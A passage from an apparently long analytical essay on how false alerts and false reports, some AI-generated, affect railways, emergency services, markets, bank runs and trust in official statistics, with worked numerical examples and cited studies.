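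Network Rail could stop the trains without believing the picture. In *Railways*, a written answer to a question in the House of Lords, the minister Hendy (2025) explained that Network Rail handled the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a passer-by. Its teams slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while others compare the report with information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure.

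The earthquake made the picture of a damaged bridge more plausible, and a forger with an image generator could produce one like it within minutes of the news.

Repeated hoaxes of this kind could become expensive. Suppose that each halt costs £50,000 and that a train running onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million. Stopping the trains is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a report is true exceeds one in a thousand. Even if 500 fake pictures arrived for every genuine one, Network Rail should still stop the trains every time. It would spend about £25 million on halts to prevent one £50 million accident, and if each fake delayed 32 services, 16,000 trains would be delayed in total.

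The police and the bus company in the earlier example stopped responding after the seventh false alert, because the harm from a wasted response outweighed the benefit of a successful one. A railway has so much to lose from ignoring a true report that it should keep responding almost indefinitely. A hoaxer can exploit that caution with any report the railway can't rule out, even if nobody believes it.

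Inspectors can also run out of time. A team that needs 90 minutes for each bridge can check at most 16 a day. If it receives 30 reports, some lines will stay closed overnight, and managers will face pressure to reopen them without an inspection. A true report could then fail to stop a train even though nobody had decided to distrust reports from the public.

Faster checks would remove most of the cost. If a camera on the bridge let staff dismiss a fake in five minutes instead of 90, and the cost of a halt depended only on its length, the cost of 500 hoaxes would fall from £25 million to about £1.4 million. But cameras can't show every kind of damage, and an engineer would still have to check for a crack under the deck.

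### Hoax calls to the emergency services

Emergency call-takers have little time to judge whether a report is real, and a wrong judgment can endanger the public. In "swatting", a caller reports an invented shooting, bomb or hostage-taking so that armed police will rush to a home or school. Axios' *School shooter hoaxes will only get worse, experts say* (2025) reported that the FBI had seen such calls increase across the United States, and listed AI-generated voices among the ways callers hide their identities.

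The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) presents a survey of 766 people who work in US emergency communications. The survey ran from December 2025 to January 2026.

| Hoax calls of this kind in the past year | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| 1 to 5 | 473 |
| 6 to 10 | 100 |
| More than 10 | 68 |
| Unable to say | 60 |

Respondents also reported 262 instances of AI-generated voices, which they recognised by a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing. That figure could be too high, because a poor line or an older text-to-speech program can also sound robotic, or too low, because call-takers would not notice a synthetic voice that sounded natural. The sample may also overrepresent centres with a hoax problem, since their staff had more reason to answer.

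AI seems mostly to have added to an existing problem. In total, 549 respondents named false caller ID as an obstacle to checking a call, twice as many as named AI. In March 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice threatened to set off a bomb unless police paid $10,000. People made such threats long before they could disguise their voices so well, but a synthetic voice makes the caller harder to identify afterwards.

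Call-takers have to treat every report as real until they have proof it's false. As with the bridge, that policy makes sense when a true call could involve people dying. Halting a train puts nobody in danger, but the Public Safety Threat Alliance warns that officers who arrive at a quiet house expecting a gunman may hurt the people inside. Each hoax also occupies officers who might have gone to a real emergency.

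Riedman, in *What is swatting and is it getting worse?*, argues that police should stop responding to obvious hoaxes. A real school shooting brings many calls at once, so a single caller describing one should make police suspicious. This test is useful for a crowded campus in the middle of the day but works poorly for a shooting in a private house, where only one person may be able to phone. Even at a school, somebody has to call first. The test also relies on the calls coming from different people. If hoaxers can produce several convincing voices, police will learn less from counting calls and will need confirmation from someone they can identify, such as a teacher on a known number or an officer already at the school.

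### Mistakes inside the official channel

Official warning systems can also send false alerts by accident. On the evening of 26 June 2026, residents of the United Arab Emirates received false emergency alerts. Lacsina reports in *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction* that the country's emergency authority soon found a technical fault in the warning system, fixed it and apologised. Residents had good reason to take alerts seriously that year, because the country's air defences had been intercepting missiles and drones.

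The authority urged people to follow official channels and not to pass on information from unofficial sources. This advice protects well against rumours, but in this case the official channel had produced the false message. In Hawaii, some of the earliest public denials came from outside the emergency agency's accounts. One employee wrote on a personal Facebook page at 8:13 that there was no threat, and Hawaii News Now's app alert slightly preceded the agency's post. According to the University of Georgia, 16% of the residents in DeYoung's study saw and shared a denial by Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii. People who relied only on the alert system would have waited until 8:45 for a correction.

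AI can also introduce errors into official warnings. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in an Alabama county asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where the storm's strongest winds might hit, and published it to get residents to pay attention to the risk. The graphic was inaccurate (Bittle, 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). Most emergency agencies forbid their staff to use such tools, but the experts Bittle consulted think many staff use them anyway.

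No check of its source would have exposed the graphic, because it came from the right person through the right account. It might still have led hospitals or shelters to prepare in the wrong places. Bittle also describes why the tools appeal to emergency managers, whose warnings are often full of jargon or leave out facts that residents need. An AI program that helped them write clearly from an approved forecast could make true warnings more effective.

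### Rumours about a routine test

Testing an alert system can cause trouble even when the system works. The US government must test its national broadcast alerts at least once every three years, and in September 2026 it announced a test for 17 November. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, describes a series of disruptions around that date. Microsoft's services failed from 12 to 14 November. On 13 November the aviation authority grounded flights nationwide because of a contractor's work on a router in Arkansas. Several banks had technical problems on 16 November, as did Apple on 17 November.

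Officials found no connection between these failures, but people on social media claimed they were signs of a coordinated cyberattack and that the test was the government's preparation for a catastrophe. Some videos predicted a 90-day blackout starting on the day of the test. One used altered press conference footage in which President Trump appeared to announce the blackout. The account that posted it also urged viewers to buy cryptocurrency. Watford does not report whether the video's maker used AI.

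FEMA replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here" and that it had scheduled the test well in advance. Vice President JD Vance and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said Americans did not need to stockpile food and water. Such denials may not convince people who already think the government is hiding something, since they would expect it to deny the emergency.

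People disagreed about what the broadcast alert test meant even though it was genuine. Players in the Hong Kong experiment had similar trouble when they saw @ and #, because nothing told them what the symbols meant. An alert test comes with an official explanation, but people who distrust the source can substitute their own.

It is unclear how many people believed the rumours. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, cautioned Watford against treating viral posts as evidence of a change in public opinion. He said most conspiracy theories fade when the news moves on, and another event starts the cycle again. Views and shares also come from people who are laughing at a video or arguing with it. The episode shows that rumours can spread about a genuine alert, but it provides no evidence that many people would ignore one in a real emergency.

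### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Officials often assume that false alarms lead people to disregard later warnings. *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018), testimony to the House of Representatives, described Hawaii's false missile alert as a "cry of 'wolf'" that had damaged the credibility of alerts. DeYoung told the University of Georgia that disaster research shows false alarms generally do not have this effect. But residents in the Hawaii study expected to trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning, which suggests people can lose confidence in one kind of alert without rejecting every message from the same system.

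Tornado warnings offer a better test, because US forecasters issue many of them and most are false, but studies of them disagree. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

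Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to report protecting themselves. Yet a county's actual record did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had experienced. People also disagreed about what a false alarm was. Someone who sees a tornado pass a few miles away may think the warning was right, even if official records class it as false for her county.

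JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). About three quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, both in that region and nationally. A county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people would take shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so.

These results are hard to reconcile, partly because the studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are more reliable than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but they could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. The two surveys asked about behaviour directly, so they depended on honest answers and good memories. Together, the studies make a modest effect plausible. A complete loss of trust is unlikely, because most tornado warnings in the United States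 are false alarms and people still take shelter.

People may keep sheltering despite false alarms because 20 minutes in a basement is a small inconvenience for protection against a tornado. Even a warning that is right one time in four is well worth obeying. An evacuation is far more disruptive, so the institutions involved need to be much surer that a warning is right before they act.

Tornado studies also don't show how people respond when their safety depends on trusting others to do their part. A family can shelter in its basement whatever the neighbours do, but an evacuation can fail because residents doubt that the buses will come, even if they believe the warning. Surveys about tornado shelters can't show how quickly that doubt grows. The false alarms in these studies were also honest errors by forecasters. People might be less forgiving after repeated forged alerts, or they might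 blame the forger and continue to trust the forecaster.

### Safeguards for alerts

On the day of its false alert, Hawaii began requiring two people to approve tests as well as real warnings. If each officer mistakes a drill for an attack once in 500 drills, and their mistakes are independent, both will make the mistake only once in 250,000 drills. The rule helps less if the same thing misleads both officers, as a recording with the words "This is not a drill" easily could.

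A second approver also adds a way for a true alert to fail. If each officer is available 98% of the time, both are available only about 96% of the time, so the chance of a delay nearly doubles. McGinnis recommended the rule for alerts that affect a large share of the population, where a false one does the most harm. For a flash flood in one valley, a delay might do more harm than a false alert. The rule also gives little protection against faulty software. When Los Angeles County sent its evacuation message to nearly 10 million people in 2025, the software didn't show that the outline of the warning area was missing, so a second officer might have approved the message too.

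Some false alerts will get through, so agencies also need a fast way to correct them. McGinnis recommended sending corrections over the same systems as the original alert and by any other available means. A correction sent this way reaches most of the people who received the mistake. It also lets each of them expect that the others have seen it, unlike a post on one agency's social media page. Hawaii added an "all clear" option to its software within two weeks. CSRIC's *Report on Standard Operating Procedures for Emergency Alerting Communications* (2020), by a council that advises the FCC, includes recommended practices for validating alerts before they go out and recovering from false ones.

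Quick corrections give attackers a new target, because a forged "all clear" during a real emergency could persuade people to leave their shelters. Agencies therefore have to protect corrections as carefully as alerts. After the Hawaii incident, the FCC (2018) required some checks on the authenticity and validity of broadcast alerts, as well as reports of false ones. In June, the FCC (2026) published plans to modernise US alerting that also cover cybersecurity.

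Independent confirmation can expose a false alert and give people more reason to act on a true one. DeYoung advised officials to send warnings through several channels because residents wanted more than one cue. But several channels can all carry a message from the same source. In Hawaii, phones, televisions and radios carried the same false alert because one officer had clicked "yes". Someone who checked her phone against the television would have become more confident in the false alert. The silent sirens were a better clue that it was false because staff controlled them separately.

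Institutions can get confirmation faster than the public if they arrange it beforehand. At 8:09, two minutes after the false alert, Hawaii's warning centre used a dedicated line to tell the counties that there was no missile, then called the roll so that each would acknowledge the message. If the counties could hear each other answer, each also learned that the others knew, as the bakers and butchers did from the loudspeaker. An official was still phoning two of the counties about the false alert a quarter of an hour later, so the roll call did not settle everything. But it gave the counties a correction more than half an hour before the public received one on the phones that had carried the alert.

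## What happens when markets and depositors act on false reports?

Hawaii's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received its false missile alert. Traders can act on a false report within seconds, and prices usually recover soon after someone corrects it. A bank may not recover, because it may have sold its assets at a loss to pay depositors before the correction arrives.

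### Why traders watch each other

Prices let people respond to a shortage they haven't heard about. If a flood closes a distant copper mine, a builder may switch to plastic pipe simply because copper has become more expensive. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could collect all the relevant facts in time to use them, because they are scattered among people such as the shipping agent who knows which freighters are half empty. He used tin as his example and stressed that buyers don't need to know why it has become scarce.

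This saves a lot of effort, but it exposes people to false reports. The builder would also have switched if the flood had been only a rumour that frightened copper traders.

Traders have to think about each other as well as about what they are trading. Someone who plans to sell a share this afternoon cares more about what buyers will pay then than about what the company will earn over 20 years. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition, where readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average. A sensible reader ignores her own taste and tries to guess what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

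A trader may buy on news she knows is false. Suppose a share is worth £100 and a false report of a takeover appears. She thinks there is a 70% chance that other buyers will push the price to £106 before anyone denies the report, and a 30% chance that the denial will come first and she will sell at £98. Her expected gain from buying is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2, or £3.60. Her purchase also helps raise the price, which other people may take as a sign that the report is true.

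Traders who know the shares are overpriced can profit by selling, which pulls the price back down. But selling too early is risky. Someone who borrows shares and sells them at £103, planning to buy them back at £100, loses money if she has to return them when the price is £106.

### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from across the world, and US share prices fell for days. Investors badly wanted to hear that he might change his mind, and the following Monday some of them thought they had. The timeline below comes from Czopek's (2025) *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* and NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings*.

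| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News host asks Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett says the president will decide what he decides |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts that Hassett said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China |
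| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the same claim |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear. At about this time, CNBC's anchors repeat the claim on air, and the channel then shows it in a banner |
| Soon after | Reuters publishes a story that credits CNBC |
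| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary has called the claim "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

Between 10:08 and 10:18, the value of US shares swung by about $2.4 trillion, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures quoted by NPR. Jones (2025) reports in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629.

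Someone exaggerated a vague answer and others repeated the exaggeration, none of which required AI. It is still unclear who exaggerated it first, because prices rose two minutes before the earliest known post. Hammer Capital later said it had repeated a headline that trading desks were already sending out at 10:09.

Rising prices helped spread the claim. The people who ran the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that they had judged the headline credible "given the market movement", Czopek reports. CNBC said it had been chasing news of the market's moves when it aired the unconfirmed banner. Prices rose because some traders believed the headline, journalists and account owners took the rise as evidence for it, and their reports gave more traders a reason to buy. By about 10:20, an investor could have found the claim on X, on CNBC and from Reuters and thought that three sources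 had confirmed it, although none of them had an independent source.

The correction came 24 minutes after prices began to rise, and the S&P 500, a broader index, ended the day down only 0.2%, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*. But someone who bought a Dow index fund at Monday's peak and sold after the denial lost about 3.7%, based on the Dow's close of about 38,300 the previous Friday. Whoever traded on the other side gained that money.

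Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China, almost exactly as the false headline had described. The headline was still false, since Hassett had said nothing of the kind. A trader who had taken the White House's denial to mean that no pause was coming would have been badly positioned for the large rally that followed. She may give less weight to the next denial, even if it is true.

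### Two earlier hoaxes

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Jones writes that the Dow fell by almost 150 points, about 1% at the time. Hilotin, in *When fake news meets oil markets*, puts the brief loss in US share values at more than $100 billion and says that prices recovered within minutes.

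In May 2023, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. It was spread on Twitter by accounts with paid verification badges, including one that imitated Bloomberg News. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department said the same morning that there had been no explosion.

The AI image had the smallest effect of the three false reports. An explosion near the Pentagon is easy to check, because thousands of people would see the smoke and reporters work inside the building. Only a few people knew whether the president was considering a tariff pause, and the claim matched what investors hoped to hear. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a false report's effect depends more on whether it is plausible and hard to check than on how good the forgery is.

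### How a false belief can break a bank

A share price can recover from a rumour because the rumour does not change the company's factories or customers. Banks are more vulnerable because they lend money for years but promise to repay depositors at any time, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of the runs that can follow, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains it with a numerical example.

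A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank puts the $100 into loans that will double in value in two years but can be sold for only $100 after one year. Exactly 25 of the depositors will need money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and expects to pay about $1.81 to those who wait for two.

If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its loans to pay them $1.28 each. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives each of the remaining 75 people $1.81. They have no reason to withdraw early, since they get more by waiting.

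The payment to those who wait falls as more people withdraw early:

| People who withdraw after one year | What each person who waits receives |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

The tipping point is between 56 and 57 withdrawals. A depositor who expects fewer should wait, and one who expects more should withdraw. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If all the depositors expect a run, they all try to withdraw, and the bank sells all its loans for $100. That is enough to pay 78 people, and the last 22 get almost nothing. Without a run, depositors would have received $168 in total, so they lose $68 solely because they expected a run.

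Now suppose a newspaper falsely reports that the bank is failing. A depositor who knows the story is wrong, but thinks it will lead 60 people to withdraw, would get $1.16 by waiting and $1.28 by joining them, so she should join them. Diamond also argues that a story can start a run even if many depositors know it is inaccurate. These depositors act on the story because they think others believe it, whereas residents in the dam example stayed at home despite believing a true warning because they doubted that others believed it.

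In this model, a run starts only when most depositors change their expectations together, which requires something that nearly all of them see and expect the others to see. Diamond suggests that a bank can protect itself with a large lobby or fast cashiers, which help keep queues off the street, where passers-by might take them as a sign that a run has begun. A bank is also safer if its depositors are varied and don't all follow the same news.

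The model assumes that the bank is sound and that any run is pure panic. But many runs start with real losses, and economists who apply global games to banks find that it takes less to start a run on a weaker bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Twitter

Silicon Valley Bank was weak when its depositors ran in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and most of its deposits were above the US deposit insurance limit. Its customers were largely technology start-ups, whose founders knew each other and used Twitter. They withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, in what a senior member of Congress called "the first Twitter fueled bank run", and the bank failed on 10 March.

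Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tested whether Twitter affected the run. They compared US banks that Twitter users had discussed heavily before the run with banks they had discussed less. According to the paper's 2025 revision, the more discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. Deposit outflows were also larger at banks that combined heavy discussion with the usual risk factors for a run. A burst of posts about a bank predicted a fall in its share price over the following hours.

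In the revised analysis, the risk depended on how much attention a bank received, especially when people shared the posts widely. Negative posts did not make the risk worse. Diamond's account would predict this, because people who can see that thousands of others have shared a gloomy post learn about each other as well as about the bank.

In an earlier draft, Cookson and colleagues counted 6,528 posts about Silicon Valley Bank between 8 and 13 March that used words associated with a bank run, such as "withdraw". Investors discussed the bank's shares first, and posts from the start-up community followed. Some posts contained clear misinformation, but the central claim, that the bank had suffered large losses, was true.

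Twitter seems to have had a similar effect in quieter times. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) studied US banks from 2009 to 2022 and divided them into three groups by how often people mentioned them on Twitter. When a bank's profits fell, its less stable deposits tended to fall too. This response was 74% stronger at the most mentioned banks than at the least mentioned. Core deposits, which insurance largely covers, showed no such effect.

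Gam and colleagues found the effect even at banks whose condition was already easy to see, where getting information faster from Twitter should have made little difference. They conclude that depositors were reacting partly to the knowledge that other people were watching. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the depositors what they were thinking. Banks that attract attention may also differ in other ways, a problem the researchers reduced by matching similar banks and by using Twitter's 2017 increase in its character limit, which led people to post more about banks they had previously mentioned little.

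Most studies of the 2023 runs had to infer withdrawals from share prices or quarterly accounts. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used confidential records of payments between banks, which show the money leaving. It found runs on 22 banks, about ten times the number that failed. But only nine of 30 banks whose shares lost more than 20% had a run, so the share prices in the Twitter study are a rough guide to what depositors did.

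A small number of very large depositors drove the runs, and there was almost no sign of a run among ordinary customers. Public signals also mattered. About 7% of the publicly traded banks in the sample (18 of 245) had a run, compared with about 1% of the others (4 of 418). Many banks with weaker finances did not have a run. On 10 March, money poured out of the affected banks mainly after the authorities announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. The announcement was accurate, but it still helped to spread the runs.

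### Could AI-written rumours start a run?

In February 2025, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study that tried to estimate the cost of using false reports to move bank deposits. According to Reuters' *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), the study estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits.

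According to Tech Monitor, the researchers showed AI-generated rumours about banks to 500 people in Britain and asked whether they would move their money. Of these, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to, and another 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw. They multiplied 405 by an average balance of £8,267 to estimate withdrawals of about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also shared the rumours.

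The projection assumes that people would behave as they said they would, and that an advertisement on a phone would affect them as much as a rumour they had agreed to read for a survey. Most people scroll past advertisements. If only one viewer in 100 read the rumour, and only one in ten of those who expected to withdraw money did so, 1,000 advertisements would move about £3,300 instead of £3.3 million. An attacker could compensate by buying 1,000 times as many advertisements, but banks and platforms would be more likely to notice.

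The average balance is another reason for doubt. Britain's deposit guarantee covered £85,000 per person at each bank at the time, so someone with the average £8,267 had little to fear from a failure. The 2023 payment records suggest that such customers seldom run. However, the survey measured how each person would respond only to the rumour, not to seeing others withdraw, which in Diamond's model turns a limited outflow into a run.

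An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the study as evidence of a possible future harm because it described no run that AI had caused (*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, 2025). Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) argue in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that the danger has already arrived, citing the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. But the bank cases they summarise involve people discussing real trouble. Before the second run on Credit Suisse, for example, posts spread widely about a main shareholder's refusal to put in more money. These cases are much stronger evidence that publicity speeds up runs on weak banks than that a forger could bring down a strong one.

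### Oil prices during the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil a day. Traders had to judge from scattered reports when tankers could pass again. On 10 March, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, incorrectly stated on X that the Navy had escorted a tanker through the strait. Wright's account deleted the post within minutes, and he later blamed a miscommunication in his department, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes 'Full Ownership' for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026).

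US crude fell by as much as 19%, and one fund that tracks oil prices lost $84 million of its value in ten minutes, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*. Wright's false post that the US had escorted a tanker through Hormuz cannot account for the whole fall, because prices were already dropping when it appeared (Bloomberg, *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post*, 2026). Prices partly recovered after the post was removed.

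Like Hawaii's missile alert, this false signal came through a genuine official channel, so checking the sender would not have helped. Conflicting statements from other officials added to the confusion. The day before, crude had reached $119 a barrel, then fallen nearly $34 after Trump described the war as almost complete. The next day, the defence secretary promised the most intense strikes so far, and prices rose again.

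Such swings matter outside the trading floor. An airline has to decide whether to fix the price of its fuel in advance. If it fixes the price at $90 a barrel and the war ends the next day, it will overpay for months, but if it waits, it may have to pay $120. It cannot decide sensibly if the price depends on which official spoke last.

Oil traders seem to have learned to discount Trump's social media posts. Davis and Geman (2026), in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"*, tracked 269 of his posts about Iran or the strait between February and August. Oil prices moved by an average of 0.73% around these posts, compared with 0.2% in a typical five minutes, but the effect shrank over time. Ben Cahill, an oil analyst, told them that markets overreacted in the early weeks and later ignored the posts because they did not match the number of barrels leaving the strait.

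The 0.73% probably overstates the posts' influence. For posts outside trading hours, the analysis compared prices at the previous close and the next opening, so it also counted the effect of any other news overnight. Reactions may have shrunk partly because traders had become less uncertain about the war. Still, Cahill's explanation is plausible. If it is correct, traders might wait for other evidence before acting on a truthful post from Trump that the strait had reopened.

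In October, Trump claimed that Iran was faking attacks in the strait to raise oil prices before the US midterm elections (Associated Press, *Trump accuses Iran of faking attacks to drive up oil prices*, 2026). Traders who believed him would have a reason to doubt reports of real attacks.

Well-timed trades can also raise suspicion when the news is true. Reuters' *Oil-Price Bets Ahead of Iran War News Totalled $7 Billion, Reporting Shows* (2026) describes bets on falling oil prices placed in March and April, just before real announcements by Trump. If some traders knew about the announcements in advance, the information was accurate but did not reach everyone at once.

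There is still no well-documented example of an AI fake moving the oil price. Hilotin describes altered or unrelated videos of missile strikes that drew millions of views during the tensions, and warns that a convincing picture of a burning refinery could move prices before anyone checked it. That is possible, given how traders reacted to Wright's post. But Hilotin discusses the danger alongside a company that sells image-verification software, and high view counts don't show that traders acted on the videos.

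### When each shopper sees a different price

A price can also become a weaker signal without any false report, if different people see different prices for the same item. In September 2025, investigators asked 437 volunteers to add the same groceries from the same store to their baskets at the same time on the delivery app Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that about 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. At one Seattle store, a box of crackers cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89, according to Good Morning America's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025).

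According to CBS (2025), Instacart replied that ten retailers had taken part, that prices never changed in real time, and that shops had long run such tests in their physical stores. Instacart ended the programme on 22 December. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) explains that the tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. The investigation showed that shoppers saw different prices, but further evidence is needed to show that pricing was personalised, meaning that software set each price using data about the shopper.

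Either practice makes a price harder to interpret. Suppose that wheat runs short one week in ten, and that a shortage always raises the price of crackers from $3.99 to $4.89. If everyone pays the same price and nothing else changes it, a shopper who sees $4.89 can be sure there is a shortage. Now suppose that in ordinary weeks the shop also shows $4.89 to one shopper in four as a test. The chance that $4.89 means a shortage falls to

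0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.31.

If she learns that her neighbour also sees $4.89, the chance rises to 0.64. Comparing prices restores some of the signal, but few people compare screenshots with their neighbours as the volunteers did.

Hayek's mechanism would still partly work. Shoppers buy fewer crackers when they have to pay more, whatever the reason, so if a shortage raised everyone's personal price, they would all cut back. But they could no longer see that others faced the same increase, which matters to someone deciding whether to stock up before the shelves empty or join a protest about food prices. For now, the damage is limited because bakers and grocers still buy wheat and flour at market prices that their competitors can see.

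### Safeguards in finance

**Trading halts** give people time to check a report before they act on it. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. That rule could not have stopped the surge on 7 April 2025, because only falls trigger it. Exchanges also pause trading in a single company's shares after a sharp move in either direction.

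A trading halt helps only if the false report is corrected before trading resumes. If exchanges had stopped trading at 10:13 that morning, when the Walter Bloomberg account posted the headline, a 15-minute halt would have ended five minutes before CNBC reported the denial. Halts also delay trades based on true news, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts.

Banks used to do something similar. In Diamond's example, the bank could announce that it would pay only the first 25 people who asked to withdraw early. The others would then know that they would get $1.81 if they waited, so the announcement alone would prevent a run. But a real bank doesn't know exactly how many customers will need their money early. If 35 did, ten of them would be unable to pay their bills.

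**Deposit insurance** avoids that problem. The government promises to pay covered depositors whatever the bank owes them, however many people withdraw. A depositor who trusts the promise no longer has to guess what the others will do, so a rumour about the bank gives her little reason to withdraw, even if everyone else believes it. Most safeguards are meant to keep a shared signal accurate, but insurance makes the signal matter less to the people it covers.

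During the US bank runs of 2023, insured customers mostly stayed and large depositors fled. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, which is far less than many companies need for payroll. On Sunday 12 March, the authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Even so, Cipriani and colleagues found runs on 19 banks the next day. Large depositors elsewhere had no formal promise of the same guarantee. If all deposits were insured, depositors would have no reason to avoid a reckless bank, and regulators would have to restrain it instead.

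**Scheduled releases** help people recognise a forgery. The US government publishes its monthly jobs report at 8:30 a.m. on a date it announces well in advance. Traders know when and where to look, and they know that everyone else is looking too. A jobs figure that appears on X on a Tuesday afternoon is suspicious because of its timing and source alone. A fixed time also prevents some people from acting before others. By contrast, Truth Social, Trump's platform, charges financial firms up to $1.2 million a year to receive posts a split second early, Davis and Geman report, and it faces a lawsuit over this. But nobody can schedule the news of a war or a bank failure, so this safeguard is weakest in a crisis.

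**Fast denial** works best when one person has the authority to settle the question and people believe her. The White House could end the tariff rally with a few words because the claim was about its own plans. A bank has a harder task, because it would deny a rumour whether or not it was in trouble, and a customer who believes the denial may still fear that others won't. According to Diamond, a bank that wants to stop a run has to convince all its depositors and also make sure they know that the others are convinced.

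*Bank Run, Interrupted*, a paper in the journal Management Science, tested messages a bank might send its customers. It used depositors simulated by a language model, which it first checked against human responses. Direct, personalised messages with strong reassurances greatly reduced the simulated depositors' intention to withdraw after they saw an alarming viral post. The results can help a bank choose its wording, but simulated depositors have no savings to lose. A private message also leaves each customer unsure what the others have heard, so a bank would probably need to reassure the public at the same time.

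Customers will also test any reassurance by asking for their money. The banks that survived the runs of March 2023 did so mainly by borrowing from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-backed lenders, and in some cases from the Federal Reserve. Most borrowed more than they had lost, so they had cash to meet further withdrawals. By the end of June, the average survivor had regained its lost deposits, but only by paying higher interest.

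## What happens when official statements and figures lose credibility?

A bank can reassure doubtful depositors by paying them, but a statistics office has no equally direct way to reassure people who doubt its figures. Hardly anyone can measure a country's inflation alone, and people rely on the official figure partly because they expect everyone else to. Argentina's government published false inflation figures from 2007 to 2015, and economists documented the public's response in some detail.

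### How Argentina falsified its inflation rate

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how Argentina's government put pressure on INDEC, the national statistics institute, in 2006. Inflation had reached 12.3% in 2005, and the government was unwilling to tighten monetary policy. The government asked INDEC which shops its price collectors visited. It also wanted INDEC to make automatic substitutions that would give less weight to goods whose prices were rising fast, and to record the government's controlled price for a product even in shops where the product wasn't on sale.

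In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC, the national statistics institute, stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the index and announced changes in method that it never explained. Its employees told the public what had happened.

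Private estimates ran about 10 percentage points above the official rate from then on, with inflation between 15% and 30% a year. They came from several places:

- PriceStats, a US firm, collected prices from the websites of large retailers. The Economist began using its index instead of the official one in 2012.
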